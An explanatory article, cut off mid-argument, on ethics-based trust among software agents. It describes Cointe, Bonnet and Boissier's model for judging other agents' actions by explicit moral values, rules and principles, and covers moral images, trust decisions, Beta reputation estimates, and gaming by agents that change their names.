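# Choosing partners by their moral record: ethics-based trust among agents with different moral theories

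## Trust, reputation and moral judgment between agents

Ethics-based trust is a decision to rely on another agent based on how morally it has behaved, as well as on whether it did what it was supposed to do. The main detailed proposal is by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier. Their 2016 paper, *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes how one software agent can judge the ethics of another's actions, and their later papers base trust on those judgments.

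Suppose a trading program must choose between two brokers. Both have filled every order on time and at the quoted price, but one regularly places large orders that it means to cancel, so that the price moves and other traders lose money. Whether the program has any reason to prefer the honest broker depends on what it records about brokers and the standards it applies to that record.

In this field, an agent is a computer system or robot that perceives an environment, forms an internal model of it and acts in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents that share an environment, act independently and can communicate. Many designs follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent stores beliefs about the world and desires, which are its goals, and uses both to form an intention, the action it will carry out. These terms do not imply that the agent has a mind. Bonnet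 (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, calls an "ethical agent" a simulation of ethics, meaning only that a human observer could judge its decisions ethical.

### Trust, image and reputation

In an open multi-agent system, no agent knows the others' intentions. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) describes three kinds of protection. Cryptography can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it. A central authority can watch for forbidden actions and punish them. Agents can also police one another by refusing to deal with those that behave badly. Mutual policing needs no central authority, but each agent has to keep some account of the others and use it in partner selection, the choice of whom to interact with before doing so. Ethics-based trust is a form of mutual policing.

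Trust has many definitions. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, adopts one from management research, on which to trust someone is to intend to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of their intentions or behavior. For Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, trust involves a decision, so a program that only computes scores for other agents does not yet trust any of them. In their example, one agent has a trust value of 0.6 and full reliability, and another has a value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. These scores alone do not determine which agent to choose, so they require a trust model to include a rule for choosing.

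They also summarize Castelfranchi and Falcone's influential 1998 account, which breaks trust into parts. To trust another agent about a goal, an agent must have that goal and believe three things: that the other can take an action that achieves it, that the other will take that action, and that it depends on the other to do so. The manipulating broker passes all of these tests if the goal is a filled order, but fails if the goal is something like "a filled order from a broker that does not cheat the rest of the market". So this account can accommodate morality, but only if someone includes it in the goal.

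An agent learns about a possible partner by observing it or by hearing from others. Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) separate these two sources in *Repage*, a software system for choosing partners. An image is an agent's own evaluation of another agent. A reputation is an evaluation that circulates in a group, and knowing it means only knowing what people say. Someone can like a person and still report that others call him a cheat, so a reputation can spread even when most of those who pass it on do not believe it. Agents use both kinds of evaluation to choose partners, and both may judge the partner by a skill or by a norm, so either can have moral content.

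### Why choosing partners protects cooperators

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why an agent should care whom it deals with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a version about trade. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's color. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each decides separately whether to keep their cap or hand it over. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are as follows, with Bill's first.

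| | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Bill does better by keeping whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 2. Any game with payoffs in the order T > R > P > S has this structure, where T is the temptation to defect alone (3 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). According to the entry, any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

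One way to avoid it is to refuse to play. In the optional version of the game, either player may do so, and both then receive an amount O between P and R, say 1.5. Defection is then no longer always the best reply, because staying out against a defector yields 1.5, while defecting yields 1. The option to stay out does not by itself make anyone cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator still yields 3 rather than 2. But it lets cooperators escape exploitation if they can tell whom to avoid.

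An agent that intends to cooperate and thinks its partner will do the same with probability *q* expects 2*q* from playing and 1.5 from declining, so it should play only if *q* is above 0.75. In general, it should play if *q* exceeds (O − S)/(R − S). An agent with no information about strangers may have to decline all of them, including the good ones. A record of past conduct helps by letting the agent raise *q* for some partners and lower it for others.

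Partner selection can also change how a population behaves. Scientific American's *Choosiness for Cooperation* describes a model by British researchers in which players differ in how much they cooperate and in how readily they leave a partner who contributes too little. After each round, a pair can stay together or split up and be randomly matched with new partners. Players whose partners keep leaving are worse off, and under these conditions cooperation and choosiness can rise together. In the agent-based model in *Nothing better to do?*, choosing partners lets individuals avoid defectors, but whether this benefits them depends on how many other partners and opportunities are available. For example, an agent with only one available broker gains little from knowing that the broker is dishonest.

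### Performance records and moral records

The manipulating broker is hard to account for in these terms because it cooperates with its client every time. Its *q*, correctly calculated, is therefore as high as its rival's. The traders it harms are not players in the game between broker and client.

A performance record has the same blind spot. It lists an agent's past results for its partners, such as whether it delivered, whether it was on time, and whether they made a profit. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir mention a model that can rate a seller 80% on price and 20% on delivery time. A broker can get full marks on both while cheating everybody else. In the simpler eBay system they describe, a buyer gives the seller 1, 0 or −1, and the site adds up the ratings. Old ratings never expire, so a seller with a very high total could begin to behave badly without much immediate effect on the score. Sabater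 and colleagues also point to a bias toward exceedingly positive ratings, which suggests that users are being courteous to one another more than they are informing the next buyer.

A moral record lists an agent's past actions, towards third parties as well as partners, as some moral theory assesses them. It overlaps with a performance record. For example, a broker that takes the money and breaks its promise to deliver has failed on both. The two records differ when a storm delays a delivery, which is poor performance but not a wrong, or when a manipulator performs excellently while doing wrong.

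Moral records also differ from performance records in what they require of the judge, the agent that does the assessing. A performance record depends to some extent on who keeps it, since one buyer cares about price and another about speed. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note that whether an interaction went well depends on each agent's current goals. But the buyers can at least agree on the day the goods arrived. To keep a moral record, a judge must first have a view about which actions are wrong. Two judges that saw exactly the same trades may therefore record different verdicts without either being mistaken about the facts.

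### The good, the right and different moral theories

Cointe and colleagues divide an agent's moral theory into two parts. A theory of the good defines what is good or bad. It consists of moral values, such as honesty or generosity, and moral rules, such as "lying is evil". A theory of the right determines what the agent should do when morality, its desires and its abilities conflict. It consists of ethical principles and an order of preference among them. Their example is a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is immoral under the theory of the good, but this theft is still acceptable under some theories of the right. An agent with only a theory of the good could judge the theft bad but could not conclude that it was acceptable.

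Philosophers usually sort moral theories into three families. Virtue ethics is based on whether a person acts and thinks in line with values such as courage and justice, deontological ethics on obligations and permissions, and consequentialist ethics on the results of each option. Kuipers observes that centuries of argument among these schools have produced no consensus. Designers therefore have no agreed moral theory to give every agent, and Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, take a pluralist approach, in which different agents may hold different theories.

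The 2017 slides give the example of an agent that manages an environmentally responsible fund and must decide whether to buy shares in a company that runs nuclear power stations. Two such agents can both value protecting the environment but disagree on whether nuclear power does so. Agents can also have different rules. *De l'intérêt de l'éthique collective pour les systèmes multi-agents*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2015), gives Robin Hood a rule against stealing from the poor and Friar Tuck a rule against stealing from anyone. When Robin robs a rich man, he breaks Tuck's rule but not his own. Two agents may also agree on values and rules but rank their ethical principles differently, so that one puts a moral duty ahead of what it wants and the other does not. None of these disagreements requires either agent to be selfish. Unlike Bill and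 Rose, who clash because each wants more caps, Robin and Tuck would clash over the robbery even if neither kept any of the money.

### Where the proposal came from

The 2015 position paper, written in French, already outlines the problem of the two brokers. According to the paper, an agent that manages investments might follow principles of responsible management but be unable to tell whether its partners share them. In 2016 Cointe and colleagues used this problem to criticize existing research on ethical agents, which in their view had looked at one agent at a time and treated the others as part of the environment. An agent must be able to judge another to decide whether to collaborate with it or punish it.

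Cointe and colleagues reviewed four kinds of design and found each inadequate for agents that must judge one another's ethics. Some engineers write rules for every situation they foresee, such as rules of engagement for an armed drone. Such an agent contains no explicit statement of its ethics, so nobody can measure how much its ethics differ from another agent's. Others have a program infer rules from experts' verdicts on example cases, which leaves the ethics just as implicit. Logic programs that encode a principle such as Kant's categorical imperative are explicit, but they judge an option by that principle alone. Cognitive architectures, which represent an agent's beliefs, goals and sometimes emotions, can justify their own decisions but did not reason about other agents' ethics. Cointe and colleagues proposed writing out values, rules, principles and preferences separately, and giving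 each agent a procedure that applies them to its own actions and to those of others. In *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020) then used the resulting verdicts to form images of other agents, and based trust on those images, in a simulation of asset management.

The criticism is fair to research on ethical agents, but models of agents that judge one another existed before 2016. The review by Pinyol and Sabater-Mir covers about two dozen models of trust and reputation, and it describes reputation as a means of social control that excludes those who break norms. Most of those models didn't explain why a norm counts as moral or what to do when moral considerations conflict. The proposal combined the detailed moral reasoning of research on ethical agents, which had not dealt with partners, with models of trust and reputation, which dealt with partners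 but included very little moral reasoning.

### Two open questions

Whether moral assessment adds anything to a performance record depends on how unethical brokers treat their clients. If brokers that manipulate the market also tend to deliver late, a program can identify them from an ordinary performance record, and moral assessment adds work without benefit. If they serve their clients impeccably, only a moral record distinguishes them from honest brokers, and the program still needs a reason to use it. One possible reason is that a broker that cheats strangers may cheat its clients once the stakes are high enough. If moral records improved forecasts of a partner's behavior, that would be evidence for this reason. Another is that the program's owner may object to profiting from harm to other people, even if the broker delivers reliably and the moral record does not improve forecasts.

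Moral disagreement can reduce cooperation. An agent with strict moral standards has fewer acceptable partners, and partner selection works poorly when partners are scarce. Two agents that would both have cooperated may each judge the other immoral and decline, which in the game above leaves them with 1.5 each instead of 2. Reputation can make this worse. In the full sense that Sabater and colleagues give the word, a reputation no longer identifies the agents who hold the opinion, so an agent that hears a broker called wicked may be unable to find out whose moral theory the judgment is based on.

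## Judging a single action by explicit values and principles

A moral record is built from verdicts on single actions. Before the trading program in the broker example can count an order against a broker, it has to decide whether the order was moral and whether it was right. These are separate questions in the procedure that Cointe and colleagues published in 2016. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier explain in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* (2017) that whether an action is right depends on what else the agent could have done. For example, the starving orphan's theft is no longer right if the orphan can get the apple honestly.

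An agent can run the procedure on its own options before it acts, or on something another agent has already done. To judge another agent's action, it works out which actions were moral and which were right in that situation, then checks whether the action is among them. It can use its own beliefs and rules or, if it knows them, the other agent's.

### From beliefs to a verdict

The agent first works out what it believes about its situation and what it wants. It then goes through the actions it knows, each of which has conditions and consequences. An action is possible if the agent's beliefs satisfy the conditions. It is desirable if the agent wants the action itself or one of its consequences. An action can be both desirable and undesirable, because the agent may want one consequence but not another. For a trading agent, buying a share is possible if the agent has enough cash, and desirable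 if it expects the price to rise.

A value support is a statement that doing an action *a* in a situation *w* promotes a moral value *v*. Cointe and colleagues write it as ⟨⟨*a*, *w*⟩, *v*⟩. A support can also be negative. For example, buying a share whose volatility is above some limit goes against carefulness. One value can have several supports. Honesty might include both never saying what one does not believe and correcting someone who believes something false.

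Moral rules turn this information into verdicts. A moral rule has the form ⟨*w*, ⟨*a*, *v*⟩, *m*⟩, which means that in situation *w*, the action *a* or the promotion of the value *v* gets the verdict *m*, such as moral, amoral or immoral. A rule can leave out the value, as in "buying shares in a medical company is moral", or the action, as in "carefulness is quite good when the price is falling". The actions judged moral may include some that the agent does not want to do or cannot do, such as saving the world.

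An ethical principle is a function that combines these results, taking account of what is possible, desired and moral, and returns true or false for each action. An agent normally has several principles, ranked by preference. It looks for actions that pass its most preferred principle and, if there are none, moves down to the next. The actions it finds this way are the right ones, and it chooses among them.

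### Applying the procedure to EDF and Legrand

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier gave this procedure to simulated traders. Their market included EDF, the French national energy producer, and Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment. The ethical traders believed that EDF produced nuclear energy and that Legrand had an FSC label, which certifies responsible forestry. These traders had one general value, "environment", with three subvalues.

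| | Promote renewable energy | Fight climate change | Environmental reporting | Moral verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading EDF** | Against | Supports | No effect | Moral and immoral |
| **Trading Legrand** | No effect | No effect | Supports | Moral |

One moral rule makes it moral to act in line with any of the subvalues. The verdict on EDF also requires a matching rule that makes it immoral to act against one, which the published code leaves out. The agent can hold both verdicts on EDF at once without any malfunction. Its theory of the good has nothing more to add, and the decision passes to its ethical principles. It has three, in this order of preference:

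1. It is right to do an action that is possible, moral, not immoral and desirable.
2. It is right to do an action that is possible, not immoral and desirable.
3. It is right to do an action that is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

The table below applies them to four possible trades, including one in a company about which the agent has no moral views.

| Trade | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
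|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, desirable | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Legrand, desirable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Other company, desirable | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Legrand, neither desirable nor undesirable | Fails | Fails | Passes |

An EDF trade always fails because all three principles exclude immoral actions. EDF's benefit to the climate cannot make up for its harm to renewable energy. A Legrand trade is the right one whenever it also looks profitable. When it doesn't, the agent may trade the third company for profit. The agent makes a moral trade it doesn't want only if none of the trades it wants is acceptable.

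A different order of preference can reverse such a result. In the general model, Cointe and colleagues describe a Robin Hood who wants to steal from the rich and court Marian, and who has a rule that generosity to the poor is moral. He ranks moral actions that he does not particularly want above desirable actions that are merely not immoral, so the right action for him is to give money to Paul, the only poor man in the story. If he ranked these two principles as the traders do, stealing from Prince John would be right and giving to Paul would not.

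### The 2016 market simulation

The simulated market had three kinds of trader. Ten random traders per asset placed orders at arbitrary prices and volumes, to imitate the noise of a real market. Eight traders without ethics followed the trend. They bought when the average price over the last 20 minutes was above the average over the last 40, and sold otherwise. If the price moved more than two standard deviations from its 20-minute average, they did the opposite. Two ethical traders used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable, and put those trades through the procedure above. Each trader started with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros. Cointe and colleagues chose these numbers to create enough trading opportunities in a simulation run on a laptop.

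They published the portfolio of one of the two ethical traders and describe it as quite representative. This trader's number of EDF shares never changed. It traded Legrand most, and bought and sold other shares when these looked profitable and no moral trade was available.

Cointe and colleagues reported a larger version in 2017, with 50 random traders, ten traders without ethics, and ten ethical traders. Over ten runs of 30 minutes, the ethical traders made no EDF trades. They bought Legrand 12,948 times and sold it 12,284 times, nearly half of all their trades. The rest were in Accor and AB Science, companies they had no moral views about.

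The principles rule out every EDF trade, so the zero for EDF shows only that the program works as designed. The Legrand figure is more informative. If the ethical traders had spread their trades evenly over the three shares open to them, Legrand would have had a third of them. The label probably accounts for much of the difference between a third and the actual figure. Price movements may have contributed too, but the paper does not give the corresponding figures for traders without ethics, which would have separated the two effects.

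In both versions, ethics guided only the agent's own trades. No trader judged other traders or refused to deal with them, and Cointe and colleagues left that for later market tests. They wrote in 2016 that they could not yet say how much ethical behavior would cost in financial performance with a realistic, up-to-date trading strategy, or how a population of ethical traders would affect a market. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that a few explicit values, rules and principles can steer a trading agent in the intended direction.

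### How specific the rules should be

The procedure's moral content has to come from whoever sets up the agent. Cointe and colleagues point out that, for an environmentally responsible fund, this person has to decide what counts as responsible, how to judge each action in each context, and how to pick the right action. For the market agents, Cointe and colleagues adapted material that organizations such as Ethical Consumer publish for investors.

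Rules can be general or specific. Cointe and colleagues give the general rule "transparency is good" and a specific rule against selling more shares than buyers are bidding for between the current price and 5% below the moving average. The general rule covers situations that nobody foresaw, but it can't be applied until someone writes value supports that define transparency. A judge can check the specific rule against the market's list of orders, but a trader could get around it by splitting one large sale into several small ones.

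The manipulating broker is a hard case for either kind of rule, because the judge in this model evaluates one immediate action at a time. Placing or canceling a single order is innocent, but repeatedly doing both with the intention of moving the price is wrong. A designer could still catch the broker by having the situation part of the rule refer to the broker's earlier cancellations. The judge would then have to infer the intention from that pattern.

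Rules that are too broad can produce strange verdicts. In their 2017 slides, Cointe and colleagues give a value support under which any action that lifts a poor agent out of poverty promotes generosity, and a rule that generous actions are very moral. Taken literally, these imply that a poor thief who escapes poverty by robbing a rich man has acted generously and very morally. The EDF rules are also too broad. They forbid selling EDF shares as well as buying them, so a trader that received some at the start had to keep them, although an environmental fund that objected to nuclear power would presumably want to sell them.

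Gaps are harder to notice because they lead the agent to permit actions it might otherwise reject. In the traders' code, an action counts as "not immoral" if no rule has condemned it, so if the designer forgets to list a company as a nuclear producer, the agent trades that company's shares like any others. Cointe and colleagues distinguish between judging an action amoral and having no information about its morality, but the principles in their code treat the two alike.

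### How to resolve conflicts

The market agent resolves the conflict over EDF with a veto, in which one immoral verdict outweighs any number of moral ones. This rule is simple and predictable, but leaves the agent with no right action if every option breaks some rule. A trader loses little by doing nothing in that case, but an agent that looks after a patient may have to act. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes an alternative in which the agent ranks its principles and, when every plan violates some of them, picks the least unethical plan. Such an agent can always choose a plan, but it will sometimes do things it considers wrong.

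A designer can also settle conflicts earlier, among the values. In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) propose separate rules for when a value matters. In their example, an agent that monitors a patient always values honesty, but values privacy only as long as the patient is not endangering his own health. A trader built this way could set aside the promotion of renewable energy in some circumstances, and would then have no objection to EDF.

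A principle can also permit more than one option. Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a case that Benjamin Constant raised against Kant, in which a killer comes to a house and asks where a man hiding inside is. The householder can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and has moral rules to prevent murder and not to lie. The householder's most preferred principle is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with bad effects if the bad effect is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and if there is a serious enough reason to act. In the paper's evaluation, telling the truth and refusing to answer both pass this test, and lying fails.

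If the procedure stopped there, it would rate giving up the victim as highly as protecting him. Cointe and colleagues add a tie-break that applies the next principle, which is to avoid anything that a moral rule forbids. Only refusing satisfies it, so the householder refuses. Most people would want to know why telling a killer where to find his victim passed the first test at all. Since the principles are explicit, they can look at how the designer encoded the doctrine. Cointe and colleagues kept simulated emotions out of the model so that people could check a decision afterwards by examining the reasoning behind it.

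### Yes-or-no or graded verdicts

Moral rules can use labels such as "quite good" or "very moral", but principles return only true or false, and the 2016 model has no degrees of desire, ability or rightness. An agent using this model therefore treats a share with one small failing the same as a share in the worst company on the market. An agent judging others would likewise not distinguish between a broker who exaggerated slightly and one who stole a client's savings.

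*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) presents a graded alternative to the veto. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. A principle is a list of conditions, each setting the minimum gain on some duties and the maximum loss on others that make one action ethically preferable to another. Suppose that buying EDF scores −1 on renewable energy and +2 on climate change, and that buying nothing scores 0 on both. If one condition allows a loss of 1 on renewable energy for a gain of at least 2 on climate change, buying EDF is preferable. Under the veto, the same moral concerns rule out buying EDF.

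Graded verdicts require someone to choose the numbers, and a poor choice is harder to spot than a bad rule. If the climate score is a little too high, the agent will buy EDF and its calculation will still look orderly. Enough good on one duty may also outweigh a serious wrong on another, unless the designer sets limits. Cointe and colleagues planned to add degrees to their model, partly to measure how far an action falls short of being right and how similar two agents' ethics are.

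### A shared vocabulary of values

Whatever the designer chooses, Cointe and colleagues assume that all agents use the same names for values and the same scale for moral verdicts. Agents can still differ in their value supports and moral rules. Because the names and scale are shared, two fund managers who disagree about nuclear power can each work out where the other disagrees. If one of them had no value called "environment", or used the word for something else, the model would give them no way to find that out. Cointe and colleagues mention agents with different vocabularies only as a possibility for future work.

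## Turning many judgments into an image and a decision to trust

To choose between the two brokers, the trading program has to combine its judgments of many orders into an image of each broker, then decide whether each image justifies trust.

### From observed actions to a score

The formulas come from the slides that Cointe and colleagues presented in 2017. They define an agent's behavior over a period as the set of all the actions it carried out between the start and the end of that period. An action conforms if the judge considers it right in the situation at that time. This sorts the behavior into conforming and non-conforming actions, and the judge then computes:

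image = total weight of conforming actions ÷ total weight of all judged actions

The result lies between 0 and 1. If every action has the same weight, it is the share of actions that were right. The judge then converts the number into a label. In Bonnet's 2023 slides, a score up to 0.4 is "faulty", one between 0.4 and 0.6 is "neutral", and anything higher is "conformant". The judge stores the label with the names of both agents and the dates of the period, so it can hold one image of a broker for the last week and another for the last year.

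Under a literal reading of the definition of behavior, a broker that placed the same order a hundred times would have performed a single action, because a set contains each of its members only once. An order that was right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon would belong to both the conforming and the non-conforming set. A designer can avoid both problems by giving each order its own timestamp and treating it as a separate action, as the examples below do.

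### Ethical images and moral images

Cointe and colleagues call the score described so far an ethical image because it uses the judge's whole moral theory, including its ethical principles. A judge can also compute a moral image. To do this, it picks some of its moral rules and a threshold on the scale of moral verdicts, such as "at least moral". An action conforms if the verdict of those rules reaches the threshold. Unlike the ethical image, the moral image does not depend on the agent's desires and abilities, which the ethical principles take into account.

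An agent's moral and ethical images can differ greatly. For example, a judge with the values of the environmental traders described earlier might assess a trader that deals only in EDF. The trader's moral image is 1.0 if the judge considers only the fight against climate change, and 0 if it considers only renewable energy. The trader's ethical image is 0 because all three of the judge's principles exclude EDF trades. The opposite can happen with the starving orphan, whose theft lowers a moral image based on the rule against stealing but may not affect an ethical image.

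Moral images are useful when only part of an agent's conduct matters for the job. For example, someone who needs a program to store confidential documents may care about its honesty and respect for privacy but not its views on nuclear power.

The threshold matters most for actions that the chosen rules do not cover. Suppose a trader makes two trades in Legrand and eight in Accor, a company about which the judge has no moral views. The 2017 formula counts every action that fails the test as non-conforming. If an action must be moral under at least one rule to pass, the trader's moral image is 0.2, which is faulty. If it only has to avoid being immoral under any rule, the image is 1.0. The stricter test suits a judge that wants partners who actively support a cause. A judge that only wants to avoid wrongdoers should use the looser one, since this trader has done nothing wrong by the judge's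 rules.

### Weights and windows

The formula leaves open how much weight an action gets and how far back the judge looks. In the simulated market that Cointe and colleagues describe in *Jugement éthique pour un agent BDI* (2017), traders can buy, sell or cancel. Each order to buy or sell has a volume and may have a price, so the value of the trade is an obvious candidate for the weight.

Suppose a broker makes ten trades. The first three are right, the next three wrong, and the last four right. Each right trade is worth 10 euros and each wrong one 50 euros. The table shows the broker's image under four ways of counting.

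| How the judge counts | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All ten trades, equal weights | 7/10 = 0.70 | Conformant |
| All ten trades, weighted by value | 70/220 = 0.32 | Faulty |
| Last four trades only | 4/4 = 1.00 | Conformant |
| Weighted by value, with older trades fading by a fifth at each new trade | 0.41 | Neutral |

Every row uses the same verdicts on the individual trades, so judges that share a moral theory could still label this broker in three different ways. Equal weights measure how often the broker acts rightly, while value weights measure what share of the money it moves is in right trades. Value weights are probably more useful to a client about to place a large order.

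In *The Beta Reputation System*, which describes a method for rating people who trade online, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) suggest value weights for a similar reason, to keep trivial transactions from having much influence on a rating. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other. If those sales were small, value weights would have made them count for little next to a sale of that size.

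However, value weights can fail badly with the manipulating broker. If the judge weights orders by the money that changed hands, the large orders that this broker cancels get zero weight in the score. The judge has to weight each order by its size when the broker placed it, which it could do in the simulated market, where traders see one another's pending orders as well as the completed ones.

Any average can also hide a serious wrong among ordinary good acts. A broker that makes 99 honest trades and steals one client's savings has an image of 0.99 under equal weights. Even if the judge counts the theft as heavily as 99 trades, the image is 0.5, which is neutral, and it rises again as the broker goes on trading honestly. If the judge thinks some acts should disqualify an agent permanently, it needs a separate rule for them, because enough good acts can offset any finite weight.

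Short windows are easy to exploit. A judge that looks only at the last four trades gives the broker a perfect score again once it follows a 50-euro fraud with four honest trades of 10 euros. Jøsang and Ismail let old evidence fade gradually instead. At each new rating, they multiply the old totals of good and bad by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1, then add the new rating. In their example, an agent gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score returns to the midpoint only at the last bad rating, but with a factor of 0.9 it falls below the midpoint at the seventh.

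This method also saves memory, since the judge stores only two running totals. But without the individual actions, it can't revise its verdicts on them. *Jugement éthique pour un agent BDI* notes that a new judgment may contradict an earlier one when an agent's knowledge changes. For example, the judge may learn that a company it considered harmless has been running nuclear power stations all along. A judge that kept the list of trades could then recompute the image, but if it has only the totals, the old verdicts stay in the score until they fade.

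### Granting trust is itself an action

An image describes an agent's past conduct, but the judge still has to decide whether to rely on that agent. Cointe and colleagues treat granting trust as one of the judge's own actions. Bonnet calls actions of this kind epistemic, because they produce a belief without changing the outside world. The judge comes to believe either that it trusts the agent ethically, given its own whole moral theory, or that it trusts the agent morally, with respect to certain rules and a threshold.

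Granting trust is an action, so the judge can apply its moral theory to it as it would to any other action. A designer can therefore write rules about when to trust, and Cointe and colleagues suggest that these rules could express values such as indulgence, intransigence and loyalty.

Bonnet defines two of these attitudes. A forgiving judge bases trust only on recent judgments. An intransigent judge trusts only agents whose behavior it judges to be ethical. A judge can be both, because the first attitude concerns how far back it looks and the second concerns the label it requires. For example, a judge that looks only at the last four trades and requires "conformant" would trust the broker in the table, while a judge with neither attitude that used the whole record, weighted it by value and accepted neutral agents would not. How strict a judge is in practice therefore depends on the combination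 of these settings.

The rules can also vary with the situation. Bonnet's slides give the example of agents on which human lives depend, where it may be moral to be intransigent. A hospital's program could then refuse a neutral agent that calculates drug doses but accept a neutral one that orders stationery. If no dose calculator is conformant, the designer has to decide whether the program should choose the least bad candidate or call a human.

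Other agents can judge the decision to trust too, but only by the dealings that follow from it, because trust is a belief inside the agent that trusts. If one of them has a rule against doing business with manipulators, the trading program's orders through the dishonest broker would lower the program's own image.

### Short records and the Beta estimate

The image formula does not account for how many actions the judge has seen. An agent whose only action was right scores 1.0 and ranks above an agent that was right nine times out of ten. The labels are also unstable at first. After three equally weighted actions, the only possible scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so no agent can be neutral, and a single verdict can determine whether an agent is labelled faulty or conformant. In simulation, images converged to values that matched the agents' ethical settings, so this is mainly a problem for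 early dealings, which are common in a market that agents keep joining and leaving.

The estimate that Jøsang and Ismail use corrects the ranking. They designed it for feedback on transactions, but it needs only a count of good and bad outcomes, so a judge can apply it to moral verdicts as well. Suppose that an agent has a fixed probability *p* of acting rightly on each occasion, and that the judge starts out regarding every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* right actions and *s* wrong ones, the likelihood of each value of *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. This gives what statisticians call a Beta distribution, and its average is:

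estimate = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary right action and one imaginary wrong action to every record.

| Record | Plain ratio | Beta estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No actions | Undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 right out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 right out of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 90 right out of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The agent with nine right actions out of ten now ranks above the agent with one out of one. The imaginary actions matter less as the record grows, so with a hundred real actions the two methods give nearly the same result.

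The Beta estimate of 0.67 is still above Bonnet's line for "conformant", so it does not solve the problem with labels. A judge that wants more evidence can use the whole distribution instead of its average. The probability that *p* is above 0.6 is 64% for the agent with a single right action and 97% for the agent with nine right actions out of ten. If the judge requires 90%, only the second agent qualifies.

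The Beta estimate, unlike the plain ratio, depends on whether the judge weights trades in euros or in cents. If the weights are in euros, one right trade of 50 euros counts as 50 right actions and gives a newcomer an estimate of 51/52, or 0.98. Dividing each trade's value by the average value avoids this. With this change, the broker with ten trades, which average 22 euros, has an estimate of 0.35, close to its plain value-weighted score of 0.32.

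Jøsang and Ismail also allow a single transaction to add to both totals, for example half a point to each. A judge could use this to record that an action was partly right, which the yes-or-no verdicts in Cointe and colleagues' 2016 model don't allow.

The estimate assumes that *p* stays the same from one action to the next. The painting sellers deliberately broke this assumption by behaving well so that people would believe them when they cheated. More evidence about their earlier sales would have made a judge more confident but no better informed. The formula can't establish whether a moral score predicts anything about future conduct, which is an empirical question.

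### Agents that do nothing

The slides define an agent's behavior as only what the agent did. Under the plain ratio, an agent that has done nothing has no score, and an agent's score does not fall if it stands by when it could easily have prevented a wrong. ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the white paper of a French research project involving Bonnet and Boissier, discusses someone who chooses not to save a drowning child and is responsible for the outcome because they could have changed it. According to the white paper, omissions need special treatment because a program has to reason about an action that never happened.

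One possible remedy is to treat waiting as an action. In the Robin Hood program that Cointe and colleagues published in 2016, agents can give, court, tax, steal or wait. When the right action for Robin is to give money to Paul, a judge that recorded his waiting would count it against him, because waiting is not among his right actions.

The judge would then have to decide how often waiting counts. Traders in the simulated market receive new statistics every minute. If each minute of inaction counted as a separate action, a trader that did nothing for half an hour would be judged thirty times, while a trader that placed five orders in that time might be judged mostly on the minutes in between. It would make more sense to count only the times when the judge's moral theory required the agent to act. But to recognize these, the judge has to know what the agent could do and what it believed at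 the time, and inaction provides little evidence of either.

### Newcomers and agents that change their names

The Beta estimate gives a newcomer 0.5. This is reasonable for an agent that really is new, but generous if agents can change their names. The broker that scored 0.35 would gain by closing its account and opening another. If a new name is free and starts at 0.5, no agent has a reason to keep a name with a lower score. Judges will then see few poor records, even if many agents behave badly.

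Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found out her story was false, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

They modeled the problem as a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. In every round some players leave for good and the same number join. Everyone can see the history of every name.

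If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. If names are free, a player can defect, collect 2, and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. The players could remove this temptation by all threatening to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population.

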